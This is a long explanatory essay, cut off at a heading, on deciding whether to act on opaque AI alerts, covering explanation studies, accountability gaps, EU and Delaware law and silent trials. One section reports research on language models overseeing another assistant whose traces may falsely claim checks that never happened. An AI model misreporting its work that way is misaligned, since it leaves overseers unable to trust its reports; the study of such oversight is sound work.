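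A model trained on the records of treated patients can be dangerous to rely on. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home might have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

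This example is a strong argument for explanations, because counting errors would not have revealed the problem. The network may have predicted deaths accurately under the care that patients were already receiving, but the hospital would have used it to decide whether to provide that care, and it had no track record for that decision. Managers can sometimes notice this problem without looking inside the model, by asking what care the patients in the training data received.

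Explanations do not generally solve the problem. For the 100 alerts, a complete account of the triggers would not identify which treated patients would have deteriorated without help. A silent trial before the system goes live can show which flagged patients deteriorate when nobody acts on the alerts. Once the system is live, a hospital could check alerts against a laboratory result that treatment does not affect. An agency could also leave a random sample of alerts unanswered, but only where a missed danger would do little harm.

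### What a wrongly accused person is owed

Suppose a welfare agency's fraud alerts are right 95% of the time, so five of every 100 people it accuses are innocent. If the agency tells those five only that its alerts are usually right, they have nothing about their own cases to dispute. They have good reason to complain even if they accept the 95% figure.

*"Just" accuracy?* raises this objection to London's view when discussing how to allocate scarce medical resources, and argues that fair procedures require explainability. Buijsman connects the dispute to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, in which a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Critics of that idea think defendants should be able to speak and present evidence even when the court would have reached the right verdict without hearing from them.

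Other writers Buijsman discusses emphasise control over one's own life. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to plan how to deal with an institution and to challenge its mistakes. A published error rate can help a campaign group oppose the whole system, but it does not help a parent whose file contains the wrong income.

Babic and colleagues answer that people need a justification for the decision, which may differ from an explanation of how the model reached it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which justify the action. An appeal judge reviews whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not investigate what motivated the ruling. Similarly, an agency could defend using a model by showing that it is reliable and that its benefits and harms are fairly distributed.

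They also describe an explanation that would not help. An imaginary algorithm for allocating donated organs uses sensible medical criteria, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Patients who fully understood the algorithm would trust it less. But the example also counts against their view, because the explanation lets people see the unfair rule and demand its removal. Officials might have done the same had they seen Dutch citizenship on the tax authority's scorecard.

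*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that black-box models cannot have reasons in the ordinary sense, because reasons require recognisable concerns and beliefs. Treating a list of influential inputs as the model's reasons may give people false expectations and lead them to rely on the model too much.

A person who follows up an alert can still give reasons for their decision, such as a missing signature on a childcare contract. Buijsman favours systems designed so that people can always do this. In one of his examples, a health insurer automatically pays claims with high enough scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without help from the software. Many of those claims are eventually paid, and anyone whose claim is rejected can ask the employee why.

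That arrangement protects people only if the employee starts with an open mind. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-scoring files knew the model had rated those files as risky. An insurer could avoid this by mixing in randomly chosen claims, so that the employee could infer little about a claim's score from being asked to review it.

Buijsman's approach also needs evidence apart from the alert. If an alert flags someone as intending violence and nobody can find other evidence for or against this, the person in charge has only the score and its track record. That may justify a closer look, but it gives the accused person no reasons, and a severe response would punish them for resembling other people.

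### How people use an accurate system

A track record usually describes the software alone, but the outcome also depends on the people who receive its alerts. If they reject correct alerts or accept wrong ones, a more accurate system may not produce better decisions. This is Buijsman's main reply to London, and it does not rely on fairness.

In an experiment that Buijsman describes, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. An AI system with 86% accuracy then gave its answer, and participants could change theirs. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a group without AI. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. If they had always followed it, they would have scored 86%.

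Telling people the error rate does not have much effect either. Yin and colleagues found that participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Seeing the model's accuracy for themselves had more effect, but people still agreed about 75% of the time with a model they had seen get only 55% of cases right.

Professionals can also trust an accurate system too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The group with the better system also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. An organisation that replaces a fairly good alert system with a better one should therefore measure again how well its staff make decisions.

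These results weaken the track-record argument as people usually apply it but do not refute it. A hospital can measure the errors that its doctors and software make together and use that record instead. Buijsman accepts that his argument about outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still leads to better results despite these problems.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong alerts

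An explanation could help people notice a wrong alert by showing that it rests on something irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested this by asking 457 doctors and other hospital clinicians to judge the likely causes of acute respiratory failure in written patient cases. Some of the AI predictions were deliberately biased. For example, one model treated anyone aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

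Clinicians working without AI were right 73% of the time. The table shows how AI changed that figure.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI prediction | +2.9 |
| Ordinary AI prediction with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased AI prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased AI prediction with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps restored about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions, and that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is three years old and used written cases with one type of explanation, so it does not show how clinicians would respond to newer systems on a ward. But many people expect explanations to help an expert see a bad reason and reject the answer, and when the experiment tested this, most of the loss in accuracy remained.

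Buijsman reports similar results from other studies. Showing people the influential inputs, or counterfactuals that describe what would have changed the output, improved their reliance and performance little or not at all. Participants in some of these studies were also no better at predicting what the AI would do with new cases, so he thinks they never received a real explanation and does not conclude that explanations are useless. Researchers can test this by measuring whether people can predict the system's outputs and then checking whether those who can are better at rejecting its errors.

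Martens and colleagues warn that a poor explanation can do harm by sounding convincing. A doctor may follow a model's bad advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes, even though the model reached that advice in a different way. Training can also make people more likely to follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment, 758 consultants worked either alone or with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on tasks that included a business problem it handled badly. Buijsman reports that on this problem, consultants with AI gave answers 23% worse than those without. The decline was 29% among consultants briefly trained to use GPT-4 and 16% among those given no training.

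The more successful explanations made the answer easier to check, which agrees with Fok and Weld's review. Buijsman cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) in which explanations designed for the task reduced overreliance and improved performance. De Jong and colleagues used partial explanations, which leave people to do some of the reasoning themselves.

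Explanations may also help people notice when a system gets worse. In a 2024 study by Spatola, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, even after its accuracy fell. The people who had relied on it most did worst. They had stopped checking its answers because it had a good track record, which is especially dangerous if an update can change the system without warning.

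People can also reject some wrong alerts without an explanation, as the officials at Kenwood did. Wood and Rebera describe a similar case, in which software flags an unarmed person as a threat and someone reviewing the footage sees that there is no weapon. If the same software controlled an autonomous weapon, the error might kill someone before anyone reviewed the footage.

### When one AI system checks another

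Organisations increasingly use one language model to check another's work, and the checking model then receives the explanation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how explanations affect five language models acting as overseers. No people judged the same tasks, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers.

Each task gave the overseer a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, along with excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation to accept or reject. In the flawed version, the restaurant failed exactly one criterion, and the excerpts always included the review that showed this. The researchers varied the trace, which is an account of the steps the assistant supposedly took and can describe careful checks that never happened.

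The main results come from the condition in which the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described.

| Trace shown to the overseer | Flawed work accepted (misses) | Correct work rejected (false alarms) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 39% | 80% |
| Short summary | About 1% | 50% | 75% |
| Detailed account | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| Detailed account with a false claim of verification on flawed work | 0% | 60% | 70% |

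Here, the detailed traces made the overseers reject more work of every kind, although many people worry that a confident account will persuade an overseer to accept bad work. The overseers' ability to distinguish good work from bad hardly changed, so the effect was much like lowering an alert system's threshold.

The reduction in misses is also less impressive than it looks in percentages. Five models each judged 19 flawed recommendations three times, giving 285 judgements for each type of trace, so a miss rate of 1.4% is only four misses. The rise in false alarms, from about 111 to 171 out of 285, is much better established.

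For about 60% of the false alarms, the overseers' stated reason was that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each excerpt eliminated that complaint and reduced false alarms in every model. Even then, longer traces increased false alarms in the three models whose weights are publicly available. For Google's Gemma model, the rate rose from 5% with no trace to 30% with the most elaborate one. False alarms changed little for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so an organisation cannot assume its own overseer will behave like the average.

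An overseer was not always less confident when it was wrong. Alibaba's Qwen model, which had the most false alarms, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected good work and 94.9 when it correctly accepted it. People reviewing only its least confident decisions would have caught few of the errors.

The value of the detailed trace depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and on what share of the items are flawed. Chen and colleagues considered 1,000 items, half of them flawed. The trace would prevent seven misses and add 105 false alarms, so it would be worth having only if a miss were more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of the items were flawed, as might be true of a fairly good system, then for every 7,000 items the trace would prevent about one miss and add nearly 1,500 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 1,500 times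 as bad.

A detailed trace might be more useful when the error is hard to find. The experiment could not test this because the overseers always had the review that revealed the error.

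## Who answers for acting on an alert, or for ignoring it

When an organisation handles an alert badly, those who must account for the decision, those who deserve blame and those who must pay may be different people. After the Dutch childcare scandal, the cabinet answered to parliament and resigned. The first inquiry also blamed parliament for the harsh law, and taxpayers, who had done nothing wrong, paid the compensation.

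*Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a paper on software development, uses a definition of accountability by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Under it, an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Blame depends on what a person knew and could control. Liability is a legal rule about who pays, and it can apply without blame, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

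*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) also distinguishes authority, the permission to commit an organisation to an action. People sometimes have to account for a process they had no authority to change. For example, a night nurse may have to explain why she dismissed a sepsis alert, even though managers bought the software, set its threshold and decided how many patients she had.

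### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but a learning machine may behave in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control. Blaming the manufacturer then seems unfair, and the machine cannot be held responsible either. Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

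Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later divided the problem into four gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists. In a culpability gap, nobody can be blamed for a harm. In the moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why it happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent it. An opaque alert mainly threatens accountability, because the recipient cannot say why the system raised it. But the recipient can still say why they acted on it, which is usually what a court or a parliament needs to know.

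Responsibility gaps can also arise without AI. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts a participant as responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it, and defines a gap as an outcome for which no participant is responsible. Suppose a company refers a user to the police only if two reviewers agree. The first votes against, then the second does too, and the user later attacks someone. The second reviewer's vote could no longer change the result. The first could have voted for a referral, but the second might still have blocked it. If one named person made the final decision after hearing both reviewers, that person could have prevented the outcome, so there would be no gap.

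The main reply to Matthias is that people can predict a system's error rate even when they cannot predict its individual errors. After a trial, a hospital using Epic's first sepsis model could have known that about 88 of every 100 flagged patients would not have sepsis, though not which ones. Managers who choose a system and a threshold with that knowledge have accepted those errors in advance, so it is fair to ask them to justify those errors. Hill similarly argues that executives exercise their authority over automated decisions earlier, when they approve the objectives and thresholds.

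*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an AI system. It would use strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, to stop companies from blaming the software's autonomy. This has clear advantages for compensation, since a victim would not have to work out whose mistake it was. But placing all the blame on those people goes too far, because it would excuse an officer who ignored identity documents showing that a facial recognition match was wrong.

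The reply also assumes that someone knew the error rate or could have found it out. Epic reported much better accuracy for its first model than the Michigan researchers measured. A hospital that relied on the company's figures before anyone had checked them therefore has less to answer for than one that kept the same settings afterwards. Nobody can measure how often a missile-warning system would miss a real attack, so the people in charge have to justify choosing to rely on a system whose error rate they don't know.

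### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person, usually the nearest operator, who takes the blame for a failure in a system they hardly controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the passengers. Unlike a responsibility gap, which leaves nobody to blame, a moral crumple zone leads people to blame the wrong person or to blame one person too much.

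*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the pattern in accounts of the Chernobyl disaster, the loss of Air France flight 447 and a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car. In the Air France case, Elish argued that the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. Omnilert's first statement about Kenwood, that its software had "operated as designed", has a similar effect, because if the software worked, someone at the school or in the police must have made the mistake.

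The operator is sometimes at fault, however. Federal investigators said the safety driver in the Uber crash had been looking at her phone, and prosecutors charged her but not the company. Uber's decision to rely on one person to watch a car that mostly drove itself also mattered.

Requiring a human to approve each alert can create a crumple zone if the approval is a formality, because that person takes the blame for errors they had little chance to catch. Suppose an agency gives one employee 240 fraud flags in an eight-hour shift, or two minutes for each. If checking a contract and a bank statement takes ten minutes, the employee can properly check at most 48 flags. They will sign off on the other 192 without a real review, and the manager who set the workload is more to blame for the resulting errors than the employee. An operator deserves most of the blame only if they had enough time and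 evidence to find the error, and the authority to reject the alert.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions about people since 2018. Article 22 applies when three conditions are met:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

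Such decisions are forbidden unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

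The CJEU (2023) held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not have the information.

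The same reasoning could apply to alerts. A fraud flag would probably count as a decision if it automatically stops a family's payment, but probably not if officials examine the file and clear most of the flagged families before anything happens to them. How often staff reject alerts would therefore be useful evidence. But *SCHUFA* was about credit scores, and the Court did not say how often recipients must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it. Police alerts are mostly outside the GDPR because a separate EU directive covers the use of personal data in law enforcement.

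### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile operator after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet said trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. According to the Austrian court, the information it had given her even suggested she was creditworthy.

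The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation must give an explanation even if its system is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

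An organisation can produce that kind of explanation even for a neural network that nobody understands, by changing an applicant's income in the input and running the model again. This helps if the recorded income is wrong, but the organisation may choose a convenient factor and leave out an embarrassing one. The applicant has a separate right to see their data and check that it is accurate, which may do more to correct a mistake.

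A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation simply by claiming trade secrecy. If it believes an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally ruled out access in such cases, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR. The ruling is less effective when a company says its system is too complex to explain, because a judge can read a secret list of weights but cannot make a neural network's reasoning clear.

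### The AI Act and the 2026 postponement

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many used in welfare, education and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and correctly interpret, disregard or reverse that output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

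Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also tell people if a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

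Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output, so an organisation cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final choice. An official can give this explanation without knowing why the system raised an alert, so the right suits opaque alerts better than a right to know what triggered them would.

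Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, citing delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates.

| Provision | Who must act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
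| GDPR, Article 22 and the right to an explanation | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 14, human oversight | Providers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26, use and monitoring | Deployers | Postponed to the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86, explanation | Deployers | Not itself postponed, but its practical effect is uncertain |

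It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems listed in an annex, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk start in December 2027. A welfare agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, and a claimant could answer that the annex already lists the systems. The CJEU has not ruled on this.

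The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI systems had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee any particular level. This makes it harder to hold an organisation responsible when an employee did not know what an alert's score meant.

None of this would help with a false missile warning, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes.

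### Directors who ignore red flags

Under US company law, a company's leaders can be liable for ignoring a warning. Delaware's courts have developed most of the rules because many large American companies are incorporated there. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company, so the cases do not compensate a student held at gunpoint or the families in Tumbler Ridge. The rules also do not cover school districts or government agencies.

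*Caremark* (1996) arose after a healthcare company paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, which includes ignoring "red flags". Either breach requires bad faith, not just carelessness.

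*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how directors could breach the first part. Three people died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board allegedly had no system for hearing about food safety, the most important risk for a company that made only ice cream. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed.

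In January 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. Officers usually have to report upwards only the red flags in their own area, but some are so serious that any officer would have to report them. That March, the court dismissed the claims against the company's directors because they had responded to the warnings.

No reported Delaware decision appears to settle whether an unexplained AI alert counts as a red flag. The lack of an explanation should not matter much by itself. A positive listeria test does not show how the bacteria got into the ice cream, yet a manager who waited to find out before acting would be hard to defend. But people know what a positive listeria test means and roughly how reliable it is, while a director may know neither about an AI alert.

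Because liability requires bad faith, a single alert is weak evidence against a director. If only one in 1,000 alerts of that kind is true, a director who dismisses one has probably not acted in bad faith, even if it turns out to be the true one. The director must also have known about the alert, and most alerts never reach the board. The case would be stronger if trained staff had examined the alert, found it credible and told an officer, who did nothing. But the red flag would then include the staff's judgement as well as the software's output.

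Directors' liability may also depend on what the alert warns about. Delaware courts have been more willing to find a breach of duty when directors ignored signs that the company was breaking the law than when they misjudged a business risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company, over a major cyberattack, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the company broke any law. Courts could also treat an alert that a customer may be planning violence as a business risk, unless the company has a legal duty to report it.

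Evidence that the alert system is failing would probably be a clearer red flag than any single alert. Suppose customers were winning 92% of their appeals against a Delaware company's fraud accusations, as people did in Michigan. If the directors learned this, and that the accusations might be unlawful, they could not easily claim that they had no warning, even if they did not know why the software was wrong. The McDonald's ruling suggests that ordering a prompt investigation would do much to protect them, even if the investigation did not solve the problem.

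### Opacity as a shield

Leaders may also prefer a system that nobody can explain because it is harder to blame them for its decisions, a claim Cofone and Strandburg develop in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026). A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on behalf of others who cannot see how well the job is being done. Cofone and Strandburg argue that agencies and companies that make important decisions about people's lives act partly for the public. These organizations can save money by using a poor system while others suffer from its errors, then use secrecy to hide what they did.

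They argue that automation moves human discretion to the people who design or buy the system, rather than removing it. Their example is an Amazon program for screening job applications, which put women at a disadvantage because Amazon trained it on past hiring data that favoured men. A bias that had been spread across many individual hiring decisions became part of one technical decision, hidden from rejected applicants.

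Officials may also try hardest to avoid the errors they would be blamed for. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of the justice system, where releasing a defendant who commits another crime attracts more attention than detaining someone needlessly. In a school district, missing a gun could end an administrator's career, but most false alarms would soon be forgotten. Administrators therefore have a personal reason to set a low threshold for alerts, regardless of which error harms students more.

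The evidence that leaders choose opaque systems for protection is indirect. SCHUFA kept its weights secret and said that the banks made the decisions, although the banks did not have the weights. Dun & Bradstreet gave no further information even after an Austrian court found its explanation insufficient. The Dutch tax authority could read its own scorecards but gave the data protection authority wrong answers about nationality. These cases show organisations using secrecy after someone challenged them, but not that anyone picked an opaque system for that protection. Buyers may have wanted accuracy or a low price.

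Cofone and Strandburg also cite research by Calo and Citron, who found that agency officials did not seem to understand the systems they had commissioned and could not explain them in public or in court. That finding is as consistent with ignorance as with strategy. The claim would be much more convincing if purchasing records showed that a buyer had rejected a readable system that performed as well and cost no more, and if the buyer's internal messages mentioned legal exposure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* offers a legal and economic argument, not a count of such cases.

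Opacity can protect the executive who bought the system while putting the employee who acted on its alert in the moral crumple zone. The executive can say that nobody could have foreseen the error, but the employee still has to explain an armed search or a stopped payment without knowing what triggered the alert.

Cofone and Strandburg propose using error patterns to decide when an organisation must disclose more. Publishing error rates reveals no trade secrets and does not help anyone cheat. If the errors fall mostly on one group, or are mostly of one type, the organisation would have to justify the pattern or reveal more about the system. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly flags 900 of 10,000 valid claims but misses only ten of 500 fraudulent ones. Its error rate is 9% for valid claims and 2% for fraudulent ones, so it would have to justify the difference or reveal more about how the system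 works.

A lopsided pattern of errors can be reasonable. A sepsis alert should produce more false alarms than misses, because an unnecessary examination does far less harm than untreated sepsis. The proposal allows for this by letting an organisation rebut the presumption against it. To do so, the benefits agency would have to state how much harm it thinks a false accusation causes, which the Dutch and Michigan agencies never had to do. Counting the misses is harder, because an organisation would first have to examine a sample of cases that raised no alert.

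### What a record must show

A later reviewer cannot rely on an opaque system to explain why it raised an alert. Some AI systems will produce an explanation on request, but *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* warns that such explanations are made up after the event and recommends relying on records captured automatically at the time. The reviewer can still judge people's decision to act on the alert or ignore it if the record contains the right information.

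| What to record | What a reviewer can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The alert as it appeared, with its time, score, threshold, software version and any cancellation | Whether people responded to current information |
| What the recipient took the alert to mean | Whether they read more into it than it claimed |
| The error rate known at the time for alerts of that kind | How likely the alert was to be true |
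| The evidence the recipient could see, and the checks available in time | Whether they could have found out more |
| The possible responses, the harm expected from each, and the reason for the choice | Whether the response was proportionate |
| Who gave advice, who disagreed and who decided | Who must account for the decision |
| What happened afterwards | Whether the organisation should change its threshold or procedure |

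Hill points out that a signature is not enough, because it shows who approved an action but not on what grounds. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logging what an operator could see when approving a decision. At Kenwood, such a log could have shown whether the word "cancelled" was on the principal's screen when she called the school resource officer.

Records also need to preserve doubts. Hill uses the term "qualification attrition" for the loss of assumptions and uncertainties as information passes from one person to the next. Each summary may be reasonable, yet the person who decides receives a much more confident claim than the evidence supports. At Kenwood, an object that staff were supposed to review had become "a suspicious person with a weapon" by the time officers set off. If every message had to include the original claim and its current status, the loss would be easier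 to prevent and trace.

Hill's argument is conceptual, and he has not tested it. It implies that an executive who receives an opaque alert with its error rate and known weaknesses may be better placed to decide than one who receives a confident summary from a fully explainable model.

With a good record, a reviewer can tell a bad decision from bad luck. Suppose 2% of a certain kind of alert are true, a needless response costs 1 unit, and responding to a real danger avoids a loss of 20 units. A response is worthwhile only if the probability of real danger is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, so a manager who did not order one made a defensible choice even if the danger proved real. But if the record also shows that someone could have checked the alert reliably and in time for 0.05 units, the manager was wrong not to order a check, because its expected benefit was 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 units, eight times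 its cost.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US government agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Thousands of individual decisions could then refer to the same dossier, so nobody would need to write all of this out for every alert. If an update effectively changed the rule being applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would give more weight to the decisions of agencies that had properly audited their systems.

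An audit describes how a system performs in general, so it cannot replace the record of a particular case. A dossier on the Dutch model might have revealed that it assigned points for citizenship, but a parent would still have needed to know which signature was missing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also warns of a "transparency fallacy", where an organisation gives explanations that nobody has the power to check or contest. A record helps only if someone outside the original decision can read it and order a remedy.

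Organisations are most likely to neglect keeping records of the alerts they ignored. A police raid or a stopped payment produces paperwork, but an employee can dismiss an alert with one click. The software could automatically save the basic details of every dismissed alert, and staff could write down why they dismissed any they had seriously considered acting on. Without those reasons, a company accused of ignoring a warning has to rely on people's memories, and knowing the outcome may have changed what they remember.

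The AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short. The attack in Tumbler Ridge came more than seven months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account. Keeping every flagged conversation for years would seriously intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, so an organisation could delete most of them sooner and keep the full file only where reviewers had considered a referral.

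## Safeguards that do not depend on an explanation

Good records help people judge a decision afterwards, but to prevent bad decisions, an organisation has to start before anyone relies on the alerts. It can do most of this without knowing why the system raises any particular alert, by comparing alerts with what happened and limiting the actions each alert can trigger.

### Silent trials

A silent trial, which hides a system's alerts from staff, can expose faults that the developers' own tests missed, as Kwong, Erdman and colleagues found in *The silent trial* (2022). Their neural network examines ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On images set aside from the original data, its AUC was 0.90. On new patients in late 2020, it was 0.50, no better than chance. The network had labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed, when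 only 136 were. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, so counting only missed cases would not have revealed the fault.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had more obstructions on the right side. Giving the network each child's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining, the network detected 97% of obstructions in a second silent trial and correctly classified 54% of the other kidneys as unobstructed. The team fixed the main fault by comparing files, without working out how the network classified kidneys.

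Faults like this often lie in the data fed to the system. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, which warns staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that a patient on a general ward may die or need intensive care. During a silent trial, before staff received its warnings, the hospital changed how it measured troponin, a sign of heart damage, and the developers had to rescale the results. They also found that the connections supplying drug records and nurses' notes were unreliable, so they removed both inputs, with no loss of accuracy.

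A silent trial can also compare a new system with what staff already do. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the P-WIN model silently in the children's intensive care unit at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026. The model predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation. The researchers fixed its threshold in advance and counted an emergency as caught if an alert came between one and 24 hours before it.

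| Method | Emergencies caught | Correct, per admission with an alert | Correct, per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-WIN, 550 inputs | 73% | 12% | 4% |
| P-WIN, 12 inputs | 69% | 10% | 4% |
| Existing rule-based tool | 39% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff meetings twice a day | 23% | 11% | 10% |

The tool already in use had a slightly smaller share of correct alerts than P-WIN's 4% and caught about half as many emergencies, so a manager who saw only the 4% figure might reject the better tool. The comparison with the staff meetings is less fair, because staff were looking for a wider range of problems. The hospital could reasonably ask whether it needs all 550 inputs, since the 12-input version performed nearly as well as the full model, although it had been significantly less accurate in an earlier study.

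The trial also showed that the emergencies P-WIN missed typically happened about a day after admission, compared with six days for those it caught. Nurses could use that fact without knowing how the model works, by not treating the lack of an alert as reassurance about a child who has just been admitted.

Silent trials take time, and correct alerts help nobody while they are hidden. The CHARTwatch developers planned a four-month silent trial, and the pandemic extended it by six months. If a gun detector on silent trial flagged what was plainly a rifle, the person running the trial would have to act on it, so the plan should state when to pass an alert on to staff. A silent trial also cannot show how staff will react to alerts, and if the danger is very rare, the trial will measure false alarms but not misses.

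*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found in the actual setting. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, who wants silent trials to become mandatory and leads a project to write guidance for them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for testing AI locally in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. London is the ethicist who would put accuracy before explanation, and his argument depends on such tests.

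Some organisations already base decisions on evaluations that hide the software's output from clinicians. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes one involving radiologists in Britain's National Health Service. Its findings were used to choose the software's settings and prepare the formal safety case.

### A false-alarm limit fixed in advance

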